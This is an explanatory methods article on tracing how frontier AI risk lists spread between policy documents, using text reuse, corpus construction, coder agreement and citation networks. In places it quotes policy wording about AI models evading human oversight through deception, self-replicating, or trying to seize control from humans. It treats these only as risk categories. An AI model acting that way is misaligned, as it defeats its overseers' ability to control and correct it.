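# Measuring how AI risk categories spread: citation, text-reuse and timeline analysis of frontier AI policy

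## Frontier AI risk lists and the question of who copied whom

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws often define it by the amount of computing power used to train a model. Since 2023, governments, international bodies and AI companies have published many documents on how to manage these models, and a good number contain a short list of catastrophic risks. The lists are similar, usually naming chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, and loss of human control over an AI system. Some add mass manipulation.

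Researchers who study how policy spreads ask whether such a resemblance came from borrowing and, if so, who borrowed from whom. They work mostly from citations, copied wording and dates. In this kind of study, an *instrument* is any document that states policy on frontier AI, whether a statute or a company's published rules. A *risk category* is a class of harm that an instrument names, such as cyberattack.

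### Two matching lists

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave US federal agencies many tasks on AI. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large, broadly trained model that could seriously endanger security, the national economy or public health. The examples it gives are "lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities "against a wide range of potential targets", and escaping human control through deception.

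Ten months later, on 9 September 2024, the cybersecurity technical committee of the Standardization Administration of China (SAC/TC260) published its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full English text as *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024). In a passage on dual-use technologies, the committee named the same three things at stake (national security, the economy, public health) and described AI as "reducing the capability requirements for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" weapons of mass destruction. Later in the same sentence, it described cyber weapons that attack "a wide range of potential targets" by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

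The match goes well beyond subject matter. Both passages put weapons before cyberattack, cite "non-experts" as a concern, and use the same four verbs in the same order. But TC260 left out radiological weapons and added missiles. This grouping appears twice elsewhere in the framework and is probably the committee's own stock phrase. TC260 also put loss of control elsewhere, under "ethical risks", and described it in quite different terms.

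SAC/TC260 supplied the English text itself, so an outside translator cannot account for the overlap, though the committee's own translators may have used American phrasing to translate a sentence first drafted in Chinese. The archived copy has no citation for the passage, but this is weak evidence that the original had none, because AGORA's editors note that their copies may omit footnotes.

Others have noticed that risk lists agree, and some attribute the agreement to independent thinking. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, compare Chinese, European and American instruments and describe other jurisdictions as "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risk. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website,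 likewise describes the pieces of a common approach as "emerging independently" in five capitals. Both works are about what governments should do next, and they assume independence without testing for copying.

### The kinds of instrument

The documents that contain these lists differ a good deal in who issued them and whom they bind.

- A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. California's SB 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), obliges large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.
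- An executive order is a president's directive to government agencies. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to certain models.
- An international code sets out practices for developers across several countries. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces in summary, is a voluntary way for companies to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act.
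- A voluntary commitment is a public pledge. Twenty companies, Zhang and colleagues report, signed one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.
- A company framework is a developer's own published rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, for cybersecurity and for AI self-improvement.
- An expert report gives advice and binds nobody. The example closest to legislation is the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which a working group wrote for the state's governor.

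The sorting is imperfect because TC260's framework is non-binding guidance from a state standards committee, which puts it somewhere between a code and an expert report.

### Diffusion, convergence and four possible histories

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) uses the political science term *diffusion* for cases where policy decisions in one country are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". A researcher who claims diffusion has to argue against the paper's null hypothesis that each government decided alone. The idea extends easily to companies and international bodies. Diffusion then means that one body's choice of policy or wording changes the chance that another makes the same choice.

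*Convergence* is growing similarity, whatever its cause. Gilardi (2012), in *Transnational diffusion*, distinguishes it from diffusion, a process that may or may not lead to convergence. Governments that borrow from one another can end up with different policies if each adapts what it borrows. Governments can also grow more alike without borrowing anything.

*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compares the public registers in which governments list the AI systems they use. The registers shared a descriptive core, but those that began at about the same time or in the same region were not detectably more alike than others. Das and Guha note that similar registers may reflect diffusion, similar administrative problems, ideas already in wide circulation, or the small number of words available for describing an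 AI system. The last explanation also fits risk lists fairly well. "Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" is a standard phrase in defence and civil protection, so two drafters could easily use it independently. They would be much less likely to both write the sequence "design, synthesize, acquire, use" independently.

Suppose, then, that documents A and B contain much the same list. There are four histories that could lie behind the match:

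- the drafters of A copied B;
- the drafters of B copied A;
- both used a common source, meaning an earlier text or adviser;
- each arrived at the list independently.

The common source is the easiest of these to forget. Francis Galton, the Victorian statistician, raised it in 1889 in response to a paper that compared laws of marriage and descent across many peoples. He objected that some of the tribes might have taken their customs from one place, which would make them "duplicate copies of the same original". Gilardi traces the modern study of diffusion back to this remark. The objection also affects how we count judgements about AI risk. If ten governments list AI-assisted weapons as a grave danger, but nine took the item from the tenth, there may have been only one judgement of the danger rather than ten. The other nine may have decided only that the item was good enough to reuse, which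 is still evidence, but of a different kind.

The American order and the Chinese framework show how comparing two texts can narrow the possible explanations for their similarity. The order came out ten months earlier, so White House staff could have copied TC260 only from an unpublished draft, and nothing suggests that they did. The texts share verbs, a phrase about targets and the same sequence, and it is unlikely that two independently written texts would match in all three. TC260 most likely drew on the order, either directly or through a later paper or translation that repeated its words.

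The two texts may still have a common source, however, and one part of the match certainly appears in an older text. The order's wording about security, national economic security and public health repeats the definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, a definition the order adopts by reference a few lines earlier. If two documents shared only that wording, a reader could not tell whether one had borrowed from the other or both from the statute. Different parts of one document can also have different origins. TC260's sentence on weapons and cyberattack follows the order closely, but its passage on loss of control, which mentions self-replication and AI systems becoming self-aware, has no counterpart in the order.

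Some of the evidence in Zhang and colleagues' own paper casts doubt on strict independence. Three Chinese companies had signed the Seoul commitments about four months before TC260 released its framework, and a November 2025 report from a Chinese government-affiliated institute refers to risk assessment frameworks from the EU, the UK and major AI developers. People on each side therefore had access to the other side's documents, so a claim of independence needs supporting argument, although none of this establishes that anyone copied a risk list.

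Where diffusion did occur, there is still the question of motive. *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) describes four mechanisms as widely accepted: learning from others' results, emulation of a model that peers respect, competition for advantage, and coercion by a stronger party.

### What citations, wording and dates record

The legislative findings of SB 53 name the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, so the law's drafters plainly knew of the report and wanted readers to connect the two. The citation does not show which parts of the law, if any, came from the report. Drafters can also take a definition from another document without citing it, and a map of citations would then miss the connection.

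Shared wording is evidence of contact even where nobody acknowledged any, but it does not show who copied whom, because two matching sentences look the same whichever came first. Comparing wording also requires texts in the same language. The order and the framework can be compared only because the framework has an official English version, and a match between translations is weaker evidence than a match between originals.

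Dates can help show who copied whom, because a text cannot be the source of one finished earlier. But most instruments have several dates. AGORA lists SB 53 as proposed on 7 January 2025 and enacted on 29 September 2025. A report published between those dates could have influenced the final law without having influenced the bill as introduced. Drafts also circulate privately before publication, so the order of publication is not always the order in which people read the documents.

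The three kinds of evidence are most useful together. The American and Chinese texts match closely in wording and their order of dates is clear, but there is no known citation between them. Even with all three kinds of evidence, Das and Guha would not name a particular mechanism without evidence of relationships between the adopters: a borrowed template, technical assistance, membership of the same professional network, or a record of the policymakers' decisions.

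### Category, wording and duty

"The list spread" can mean three things, and a study that measures one has not measured the others. More instruments may name the same category of risk, such as loss of control. More may use the same wording. Or more may impose the same duty, meaning what a developer or agency has to do about the risk.

The loss-of-control category has spread with little shared wording. Executive Order 14110 describes a model evading human oversight through deception, TC260 wrote of AI acquiring outside resources and trying to seize control from humans, and SB 53 describes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Someone coding the three documents by hand would record three matches, but software that searches for long runs of identical words would probably find none. Hand coding is also difficult because documents can cover a category to different degrees. Version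 1.0 of the Chinese framework already mentioned nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, yet Sheehan and Singer (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, list CBRN misuse among the areas that evolved significantly in version 2.0, a year later. Lists also differ in which risks they include. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, harmful manipulation is one of four risks that companies must always assess under the EU code. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it.

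Similar wording can have different legal effects in different documents. The sentence about non-experts helped to define a legal class of models in the American order, but nearly the same sentence only describes a danger in the Chinese framework, which is non-binding. Zhang and colleagues call the text of New York's RAISE Act nearly identical to that of California's SB 53, but the maximum penalty for repeat violations in New York is three million dollars, compared with California's maximum of one million.

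The duties vary more than the lists do. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Developers must publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the EU code commit to judging whether a model's risks are acceptable and deciding on that basis whether to proceed. The Seoul signatories went further on paper and promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight of the twenty had not done so by Zhang and colleagues' count. Anthropic, one of the signatories, revised its framework in February 2026 and dropped a commitment to pause development if safety measures were inadequate, a change that would not show up in a count of risk categories.

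Governments also drop risk categories. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, so the federal list was no longer in force when California enacted SB 53, while a closely similar list remained in the Chinese framework. Trump's June 2026 order uses only one risk category, advanced cyber capabilities, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". It does not bring back CBRN weapons or the evasion of human control. Some of its tasks resemble tasks in the old order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

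## Assembling the documents: coverage, versions and units of comparison

A researcher who collected only the frontier AI rules now in force would leave out Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded. The order is the most likely source of TC260's sentence about non-experts, so without it the sentence would look like the committee's own work. Better comparison software cannot correct errors of this kind, because it can only compare the documents that were collected.

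To build the collection, or *corpus*, the researcher defines the population of documents, collects every version of each one, records the dates, cleans the text, splits it into units, and codes which risk categories each unit names.

### Which documents belong

The population should include documents that failed or lapsed, because drafters can borrow from a failed bill as easily as from a law. The American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, for example, worked from a corpus of 1,804 bills. The population should also include documents from before the period of interest, because if two documents share an earlier source that the corpus lacks, one will look like a copy of the other.

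AGORA can serve as a ready-made corpus. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues counted 168 fully annotated documents in July 2024, of which 140 were US federal laws or regulations. The archive has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Expanded Collaboration to Boost Critical AI Governance Data and Tracking Tool*.

The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* sets out the selection rules for AGORA, which the Observatory runs as part of CSET. A document must "directly and substantively" address AI, which generally excludes laws older than modern machine learning, such as the USA PATRIOT Act. Someone who traced the order's borrowed wording through AGORA alone would therefore stop at an AI document, perhaps the order itself, and date the wording about two decades too late. A single screener decides whether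 each document qualifies, and documents that mention AI only in their findings or explanatory preamble are excluded.

Coverage is uneven too. AGORA's editors aim for completeness on US federal laws, regulations and executive orders since 2020, but they have collected state, foreign and company documents ad hoc, and these include most instruments with frontier risk lists. If the number of AGORA documents naming CBRN weapons doubled in a year, drafters might have written more of them, or the editors might have added existing ones.

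An AGORA document can be a whole law or, as the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Expanded AGORA Collaboration* explains, an AI-focused portion of a longer text. The annual US defence authorisation act is split into several documents, so a count of documents can count one decision by Congress several times.

### Overton and the missing reference

Overton, an index of policy documents on every subject, is far larger than AGORA, and its software also detects references. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a June 2025 snapshot of about 17.5 million documents. The software had found a reference to another policy document in 10.6% of them and to scholarly work in 7.7%.

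The rates behind these averages vary widely by source type and language. Government sources accounted for 85.7% of the documents, but only 7.4% of government documents had a detected policy reference, compared with 38.0% of think tank documents. For scholarly references, the figures were 4.7% and 31.0%. English-language documents made up 67.1% of the index and contained 82.1% of the policy references, while Japanese-language documents had noticeably few references of either kind. A citation map drawn from Overton will therefore tend to show think tanks as better connected than governments, whatever the real pattern of borrowing.

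Some of the gap comes from how Overton finds references. Its crawlers collect documents from the websites of selected organisations, as Szomszor and Adie explain in *Overton* (2022). The software then searches the full text for strings that look like references and picks out elements such as the source, title and year. For a scholarly work, it looks these up in Crossref, a registry of academic publications, to find the work's DOI, a permanent identifier. For a policy document, it looks for a match in the documents already in Overton.

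A real reference can drop out at any of these points. The cited policy document may not be in the index. The cited research may have no DOI, which is common for company reports and blog posts on AI safety. The reference may also lack the usual format. SB 53, for example, mentions the "Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy" in the middle of a sentence, with no author or year. The method works best on Western reference styles, and Murat and colleagues warn that it is more likely to miss references in Chinese and Japanese documents. When matching scholarly references, Overton also accepts some misses in order to record fewer false matches.

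A link in Overton is fairly good evidence that one document cites another, but the lack of a link is weak evidence that there is no citation. There are only a few dozen frontier AI instruments, so a researcher can check them for citations by hand.

Trends over time are also hard to interpret. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024), in *Science cited in policy documents*, reported that about 14.5% of the 2.73 million documents in Overton in June 2020 had a detected scientific reference. The later figure of 7.7% is about half that, but the index had grown more than sixfold, and government documents, which seldom cite research, made up an increasing share of it. Murat and colleagues leave open whether the use of science declined at all. References between policy documents, by contrast, appear more often in recent documents, possibly because the software has more earlier documents to match them against.

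### Every version, with its dates

Comparing only final texts can miss copying because drafters keep editing. If a bill in one state contains a distinctive phrase in March, drafters in a second state copy it in May, and the first state removes it in July, the two enacted laws will not share the phrase. A slow legislature may also write a phrase first and enact it last, so enactment dates would make the original look like the copy.

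The remedy is to save each version as a separate file with its own date, from the bill as introduced through every amended text to the enacted law. Codes and frameworks need the same treatment, including each draft of the EU Code of Practice. AGORA's records have fields for the dates of proposal and most recent activity, such as enactment, but none for the amendments in between. For SB 53, that leaves a gap of almost nine months, which a researcher would have to fill from the legislature's own records.

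Archives also change. The Emerging Technology Observatory published version 1.30.0 of its *AGORA Dataset* (2026) on 16 June, and the editors revise existing records as well as adding new ones, so a study that does not name the release it used is hard to repeat.

### Cleaning the text

Comparison software needs plain text, but many official documents are PDFs, and converting them introduces some errors. A PDF keeps the line breaks of the printed page, so "radiological" may come out as "radiolog-" and "ical", and a page number may land in the middle of a sentence. If the software compares runs of five consecutive words, one damaged word can prevent matches in all five overlapping runs that contain it, so the software may miss a short list that was copied.

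AGORA's plain-text files save some of this work, but its editors warn that the files are unofficial, reformatted and possibly out of date. AGORA's copy of SB 53 has a stray symbol in the heading "@SEC. 4" and gives the law's computing threshold as "10^26". Where a document prints the 26 as a superscript, careless conversion to plain text produces "1026". The law also gives sums in both words and figures, as in "one billion dollars ($1,000,000,000)", where another drafter might write "$1 billion".

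Converting numbers to a single form solves most of these problems, but deleting the numbers would hide real differences between documents. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's, and the two would look the same without the exponents. Keeping the raw file beside the cleaned one is safest.

Translation may have helped create the match between TC260's sentence and the American order, but it can also hide matches, because two translators may put the same Chinese phrase into different English words. The corpus should therefore record the original language and, where possible, the translator. It should also treat translations as versions of one document, so that one policy in three languages is not counted as three. Overton does this, and its 17.5 million documents consist of more than 19.6 million PDFs, some of them translations.

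### Splitting documents into units

Risk lists are short. SB 53's list, including the opening of the definition, takes up about 130 words in a statute of several thousand, so a similarity score for whole statutes would hardly change if another law copied only the list. Treating each lettered clause as a separate unit causes a different problem, because the comparison loses the order of the clauses, which was part of the evidence linking TC260's sentence to the American one.

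The list of risks also tends to be in a different part of the document from the duties that depend on it. Drafters often define a term once and use it throughout. SB 53, for example, names the risks in its definition of "catastrophic risk", and the sections on what developers must publish repeat only the term. The EU AI Act has its list in a recital, an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles, and the EU code has its list in an appendix. A researcher who collected only the sections that impose duties could miss all three lists.

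AGORA's tags are prone to this error. Annotators tag each segment by itself, without looking up the terms it uses, and consider only operative text (text with practical effect). A duty to assess "catastrophic risks" would not receive a tag for the weapons named in the definition of that term, and a recital would normally receive no tags. SB 53's findings name "hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" and mention the California Report, but a corpus of operative text would omit both passages.

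SB 53 also contains its full list twice. The second version, in the whistleblower protections, replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model" and shortens "if the conduct had been committed by a human" to "if committed by a human". If a later bill copied the second version exactly, a researcher who had kept only the first would mistake it for an edited copy.

### Coding the risk categories

Once the units are ready, coders read each one and record which risk categories appear in it. AGORA has 77 thematic tags, but its editors designed them for AI law in general, so a study of CBRN weapons, cyberattack and loss of control will probably need its own codebook.

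The codebook must define how much text counts as coverage. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used scores for 684 federal documents from AGORA on 24 kinds of risk. A score of 1 meant no mention, 2 a brief mention, and 3 explicit governance measures, typically in a paragraph or more. To count as coverage, the text had to address the risk itself. For example, a description of oversight bodies counted as coverage of "governance failure" only if it explained how those bodies might fail. For nearly every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it scored 3, so raising the cut-off from 2 to 3 would more than halve the category's apparent spread.

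The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned those scores. Researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. That test was small, and a systematic validation was still under way when the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance* described the project, using a 23 March 2026 snapshot of AGORA. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns that the model tends to overstate coverage in documents that use governance language. This may partly explain why governance failure was among the most covered risks in CSET's preliminary results.

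Careful human readers would also disagree about some passages. One clause of SB 53 covers a cyberattack that a model carries out "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". One coder may record only cyberattack, while another adds loss of control. If different coders handle the California and New York laws, analysts could later mistake the coders' disagreement for a difference between the laws.

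For this reason, two people usually code the same sample separately and measure how well they agree. The simple percentage of agreement can flatter them, because two coders who nearly always answer "no" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of units on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each answers "yes". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 units names loss of control:

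| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 5 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 65 |

The two coders agree on 85 of 100 units, so $p_o$ is 0.85. Coder A answers "yes" 25% of the time and coder B 30%. By chance, both would say "yes" to 7.5% of units (0.25 × 0.30) and "no" to 52.5% (0.75 × 0.70), which makes $p_e$ 0.60. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.63.

Kappa can be low for rare categories even when coders agree on most units. Suppose two coders both say "yes" to 2 units and both say "no" to 90, and each alone says "yes" to 4 of the other 8. They agree on 92% of units, but chance alone would give about 89%, so kappa is 0.29. AGORA's tags are similarly imbalanced, since half the annotated documents in 2024 had 8 tags or fewer out of 77. Arnold and colleagues reported a different measure, Gwet's AC1, which assumes less chance agreement when a category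 is rare. In the example above, AC1 is 0.91.

In a test of AGORA's tagging, two separate teams tagged the same 21 documents. Their agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.83 overall but ranged from 0.43 to 1 across the tags. The overall figure therefore does not show how reliable any particular tag is, and it is not equivalent to a kappa of 0.83. Each team had a second annotator review the first one's work, as AGORA normally does. However, the public archive also contains records that have not yet been reviewed this way, such as the entry for SB 53, whose tags are listed as awaiting validation.

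Kappa can be much lower when the question is loose. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two people who rated the relevance of 280 papers reached a kappa of 0.31. Agreement between a person and a language model was 0.17 in one pairing and about zero in another. It is easier to judge whether a passage names nuclear weapons than whether a paper is relevant, so policy coders should agree more, but these figures are a good reason to check a model's codes against human ones.

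A high kappa does not mean the codes are right, since both coders may be following the same bad rule. Such mistakes do the most harm in early documents. If both coders read loss of control into a vague passage from 2019, the category will seem to begin there, and the document that introduced it will look like a later adopter.

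## Citation networks among policy documents

Drafters leave shared wording behind whether they mean to or not, but they add citations on purpose. A *citation network* draws those citations as a graph. Each document is a point, and an arrow runs from the citing document to the one it cites. The same information fits in a grid of ones and zeros, the citation matrix $A$:

$$A_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if document } i \text{ cites document } j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

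Most measures of a citation network are sums or products of this matrix, and six real documents are enough to show how to calculate them by hand.

### A network of six documents

From oldest to newest, the six are:

- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a company framework that first appeared before the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024;
- METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), in which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and reprinted excerpts from them;
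- *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which came out in June 2025;
- California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025;
- *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria;
- the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert review that governments set up after the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

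In the matrix below, each row shows what one document cites, and the documents run from newest to oldest.

| Citing document | International Report | Stelling and colleagues | SB 53 | California Report | METR | DeepMind framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SB 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| California Report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
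| METR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepMind framework | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row for the International Report covers only references 970 to 1176, which mostly concern risk management and safeguards, and the row for Stelling and colleagues covers only references from the opening sections. Checking the full reference lists of these two documents, the newest in the set, could change some of the zeros in their rows to ones.

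A citation of any version of the METR document or the DeepMind framework counts as a citation of that document. For example, the International Report cites versions 1.0 and 3.0 of the framework, and the two citations are recorded as a single 1. The example leaves out the first edition of the International Report, from January 2025, which the California Report cites. Counting both editions as one document would create a cycle in which each of three documents appears to be a source for the other two: the International Report cites SB 53, SB 53 names the California Report, and the California Report cites the International Report. With the 2025 edition left out, all the 1s lie above the diagonal, as they should when documents cite only earlier work.

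### In-degree and the advantage of age

A document's *in-degree* is the number of documents that cite it, which equals the sum of its column. The DeepMind framework has the highest in-degree, at three. SB 53 and the METR document have two each, the California Report and Stelling and colleagues have one each, and the International Report has zero.

This ranking favours old documents. Five later documents could have cited the DeepMind framework, but only one could have cited Stelling and colleagues. A simple correction is to ask how many citations each document would receive if authors chose at random from whatever already existed. Suppose document $i$ makes $r_i$ citations within the network and $n_i$ documents came before it. Each of those earlier documents can then expect $r_i/n_i$ citations from it, and the expected in-degree of document $j$ is

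$$E_j = \sum_{i \text{ later than } j} \frac{r_i}{n_i}$$

Dividing the International Report's four citations evenly among five earlier documents gives each 0.8. Stelling and colleagues add 3/4, SB 53 adds 1/3, and the California Report adds 0. The METR document adds 1 to the DeepMind framework, because that is the only earlier document it could cite.

| Document | Later documents | Actual citations | Expected from age alone |
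|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind framework | 5 | 3 | 2.88 |
| METR | 4 | 2 | 1.88 |
| California Report | 3 | 1 | 1.88 |
| SB 53 | 2 | 2 | 1.55 |
| Stelling and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| International Report | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The framework's three citations are almost exactly the number expected for its age. SB 53 exceeds its expected count by the most, because both documents that could cite it did. Six documents are far too few for these differences to mean much, but the same calculation works on a network of several hundred. A researcher can then repeat the random assignment thousands of times and see how often chance alone produces an in-degree as high as the real one.

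Another option is to count only the citations each document receives within a fixed period, such as its first year. This makes old and new documents comparable, but it discards later citations, such as those in slow-moving legislation.

### Shared references and shared readers

*Bibliographic coupling* counts the references that two documents have in common. To get the count, multiply the matrix by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns swapped):

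$$(AA^{\mathsf T})_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{jk}$$

A term in this sum is 1 only when $i$ and $j$ both cite document $k$. The International Report and the paper by Stelling and colleagues both cite SB 53, METR and the DeepMind framework, so their coupling is 3.

Documents with long reference lists will share more references simply because they have more. *Jaccard similarity* allows for this by dividing the number of shared references by the number that appear in either list. The two lists here contain four and three references and share three, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 3 − 3), or 0.75.

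That figure is so high because the matrix has only six columns. In practice, researchers add a column for every outside work that any of the documents cites, which can change the coupling values considerably. The California Report cites none of the other five documents, so its coupling with the International Report is zero in the small matrix. But its full list of 145 references shares at least six with the International Report's 207. The shared references include a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft and a paper on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Counting six shared references gives a Jaccard similarity of 6 / (145 + 207 − 6), or about 0.017.

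Two more pairs of citations may refer to the same source. Both reports cite Henry Wu on AI whistleblowing, but with different titles and years. Both also cite a model card (a developer's summary of a model and its tests) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only one calls it a "preview". Counting both pairs as matches raises the similarity by about a third, to 0.023.

Both figures are low, but reference lists can differ almost completely even when some of the same people worked on both documents. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California Report, both belonged to the writing group of the International Report. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International Report, reviewed a draft of the California Report.

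*Co-citation* looks at the same matrix from the other side and counts the documents that cite both members of a pair:

$$(A^{\mathsf T}A)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ki}A_{kj}$$

SB 53 and the METR document have a co-citation count of 2, although neither cites the other. Coupling is fixed once both documents are out, but co-citation can grow for years because it depends on later authors. It therefore measures how readers group documents. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear together in METR's comparison, in the International Report, in Stelling and colleagues and in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025), which proposes more detailed frameworks. All four treat the three frameworks as examples of one type of policy. This does not show whether any of the companies borrowed from another's framework.

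### Main path analysis

In-degree, coupling and co-citation use only the citations directly to or from a document. *Main path analysis* traces whole chains of citations, from documents that nothing in the network cites to documents that cite nothing else in the network, and picks out the most heavily traversed routes.

Here, all six routes start at the International Report and end at either the California Report or the DeepMind framework. An arrow's weight is the number of routes that use it. The arrow from the International Report to Stelling and colleagues has a weight of three. The arrows from SB 53 to the California Report and from METR to the DeepMind framework each have a weight of two, and the other six arrows each have a weight of one.

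Adding up the weights along each route gives a tie for first place, with a total of 6 each. In order of time, the winners are:

- California Report → SB 53 → Stelling and colleagues → International Report;
- DeepMind framework → METR → Stelling and colleagues → International Report.

One line runs through legislation and the other through company policy, and they meet in an assessment of company frameworks. The lines give a reasonable sketch of how these documents refer to one another, but they are a poor guide to how risk categories spread, because the weights depend only on the number of routes. The heaviest arrow represents a sentence in which the International Report cites Stelling and colleagues for the point that company frameworks seldom set explicit numerical risk thresholds. That citation does not pass on a risk category. To trace loss of control, for example, a researcher would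 have to read every citing sentence and keep only the arrows that concern that category.

The legislative history also starts before the six documents. The California Report cites an early version of New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, HB 3506, as examples of state proposals to make developers publish safety protocols. The report came out before SB 53 became law, so ideas could have travelled into California as well as out of it.

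### Citation studies of AI policy

Some citation studies of AI policy map links from policy documents to research. *MAIR* (2021) compared 196 policy documents with 164,105 AI preprints, looking for preprint identifiers or for a title and author together. It found 202 links from 37 of the documents to 146 papers. The network has no links between policy documents, and it predates all six documents above. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) reviews more recent research on AI governance documents but concentrates on its own two methods, reading for themes and using software to find topics. Neither work contains a citation network of frontier AI instruments.

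The fullest recent study of citations between AI policy documents is *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), which examined the guidance that education departments in 35 US states and Puerto Rico have issued on AI. The guidance covers matters such as plagiarism, student privacy and teacher training rather than catastrophic risk, so the study's figures cannot be applied to CBRN weapons or cyberattack. The situation is similar, though, in that many authorities wrote about the same new technology within about three years and could read one another's work.

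Memon and colleagues searched the 36 documents for web links, the names of known organisations and laws, and the names of other states, rather than relying on formatted references. After they removed links to a state's own website, mentions of products and similar noise, 5,351 references to 328 distinct sources remained. Of the final pairs of state and source, 35.5% were found only through a link and 28.8% only through a name. A search for links alone would have missed laws, because they have no website of their own.

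The documents range from 2 to 408 pages, so the researchers counted each source once per state, however often it appeared. The states' sources overlap little. Two-thirds appear in only one state's guidance, and the mean Jaccard similarity across all 630 pairs of states is 0.13. States in the same region were no more alike than states in different regions. The 0.13 is not comparable with the 0.017 above, because Memon and colleagues matched organisations and laws, not individual publications, so two states that cite different pages by the same nonprofit count as a match. The shared sources are mostly federal law and a few national nonprofits. FERPA, the federal student privacy law, appears in 29 of the 36 documents, and TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes model guidance, appears in 28.

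Twenty-one of the 36 cite at least one other state, with 61 such citations in all. One of the researchers read each passage to judge whether the citing state had taken something from the other. It had done so and acknowledged it in only 8 cases, as when Wisconsin presents material as "borrowed from" Washington. Of the remaining 53, 36 are footnotes or entries in reference lists, and 17 are items in lists of resources. Counting every citation as a borrowing would overstate acknowledged borrowing more than sevenfold. The coding is open to dispute, since two of the 8 adoptions were coded as plain references until a second reading.

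Oregon, North Carolina and Washington, three of the earliest states to publish, are among the most cited. Publishing early helped them but does not fully explain their citation counts, because California published a month after Oregon and only four states cite it. Memon and colleagues did not adjust for age. Adjusting for it would take some care, because they used the latest version of each document, and Oregon's is from June 2026. Other states can cite a state's guidance once it is first published, but that state can add citations to its own guidance until its latest revision. Memon disclosed having coauthored Washington's guidance.

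Comparing the texts revealed borrowing that citation counts would have missed. Memon and colleagues compared each state's guidance with TeachAI's and found 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences. The phrases overlap, so a single copied passage of 100 words produces 91 of them, and the total measures the amount of shared text rather than the number of separate borrowings. Wyoming used TeachAI's template word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted it. Utah cites no other state in the network, but its guidance shares a source with Wyoming's, and a reader who saw only those two texts might well conclude that one state had copied the other.

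Memon and colleagues describe the states as interdependent rather than as independent laboratories. They have strong evidence that states drew on shared sources, but much weaker evidence that states borrowed directly from each other, because it rests mainly on eight acknowledged cases.

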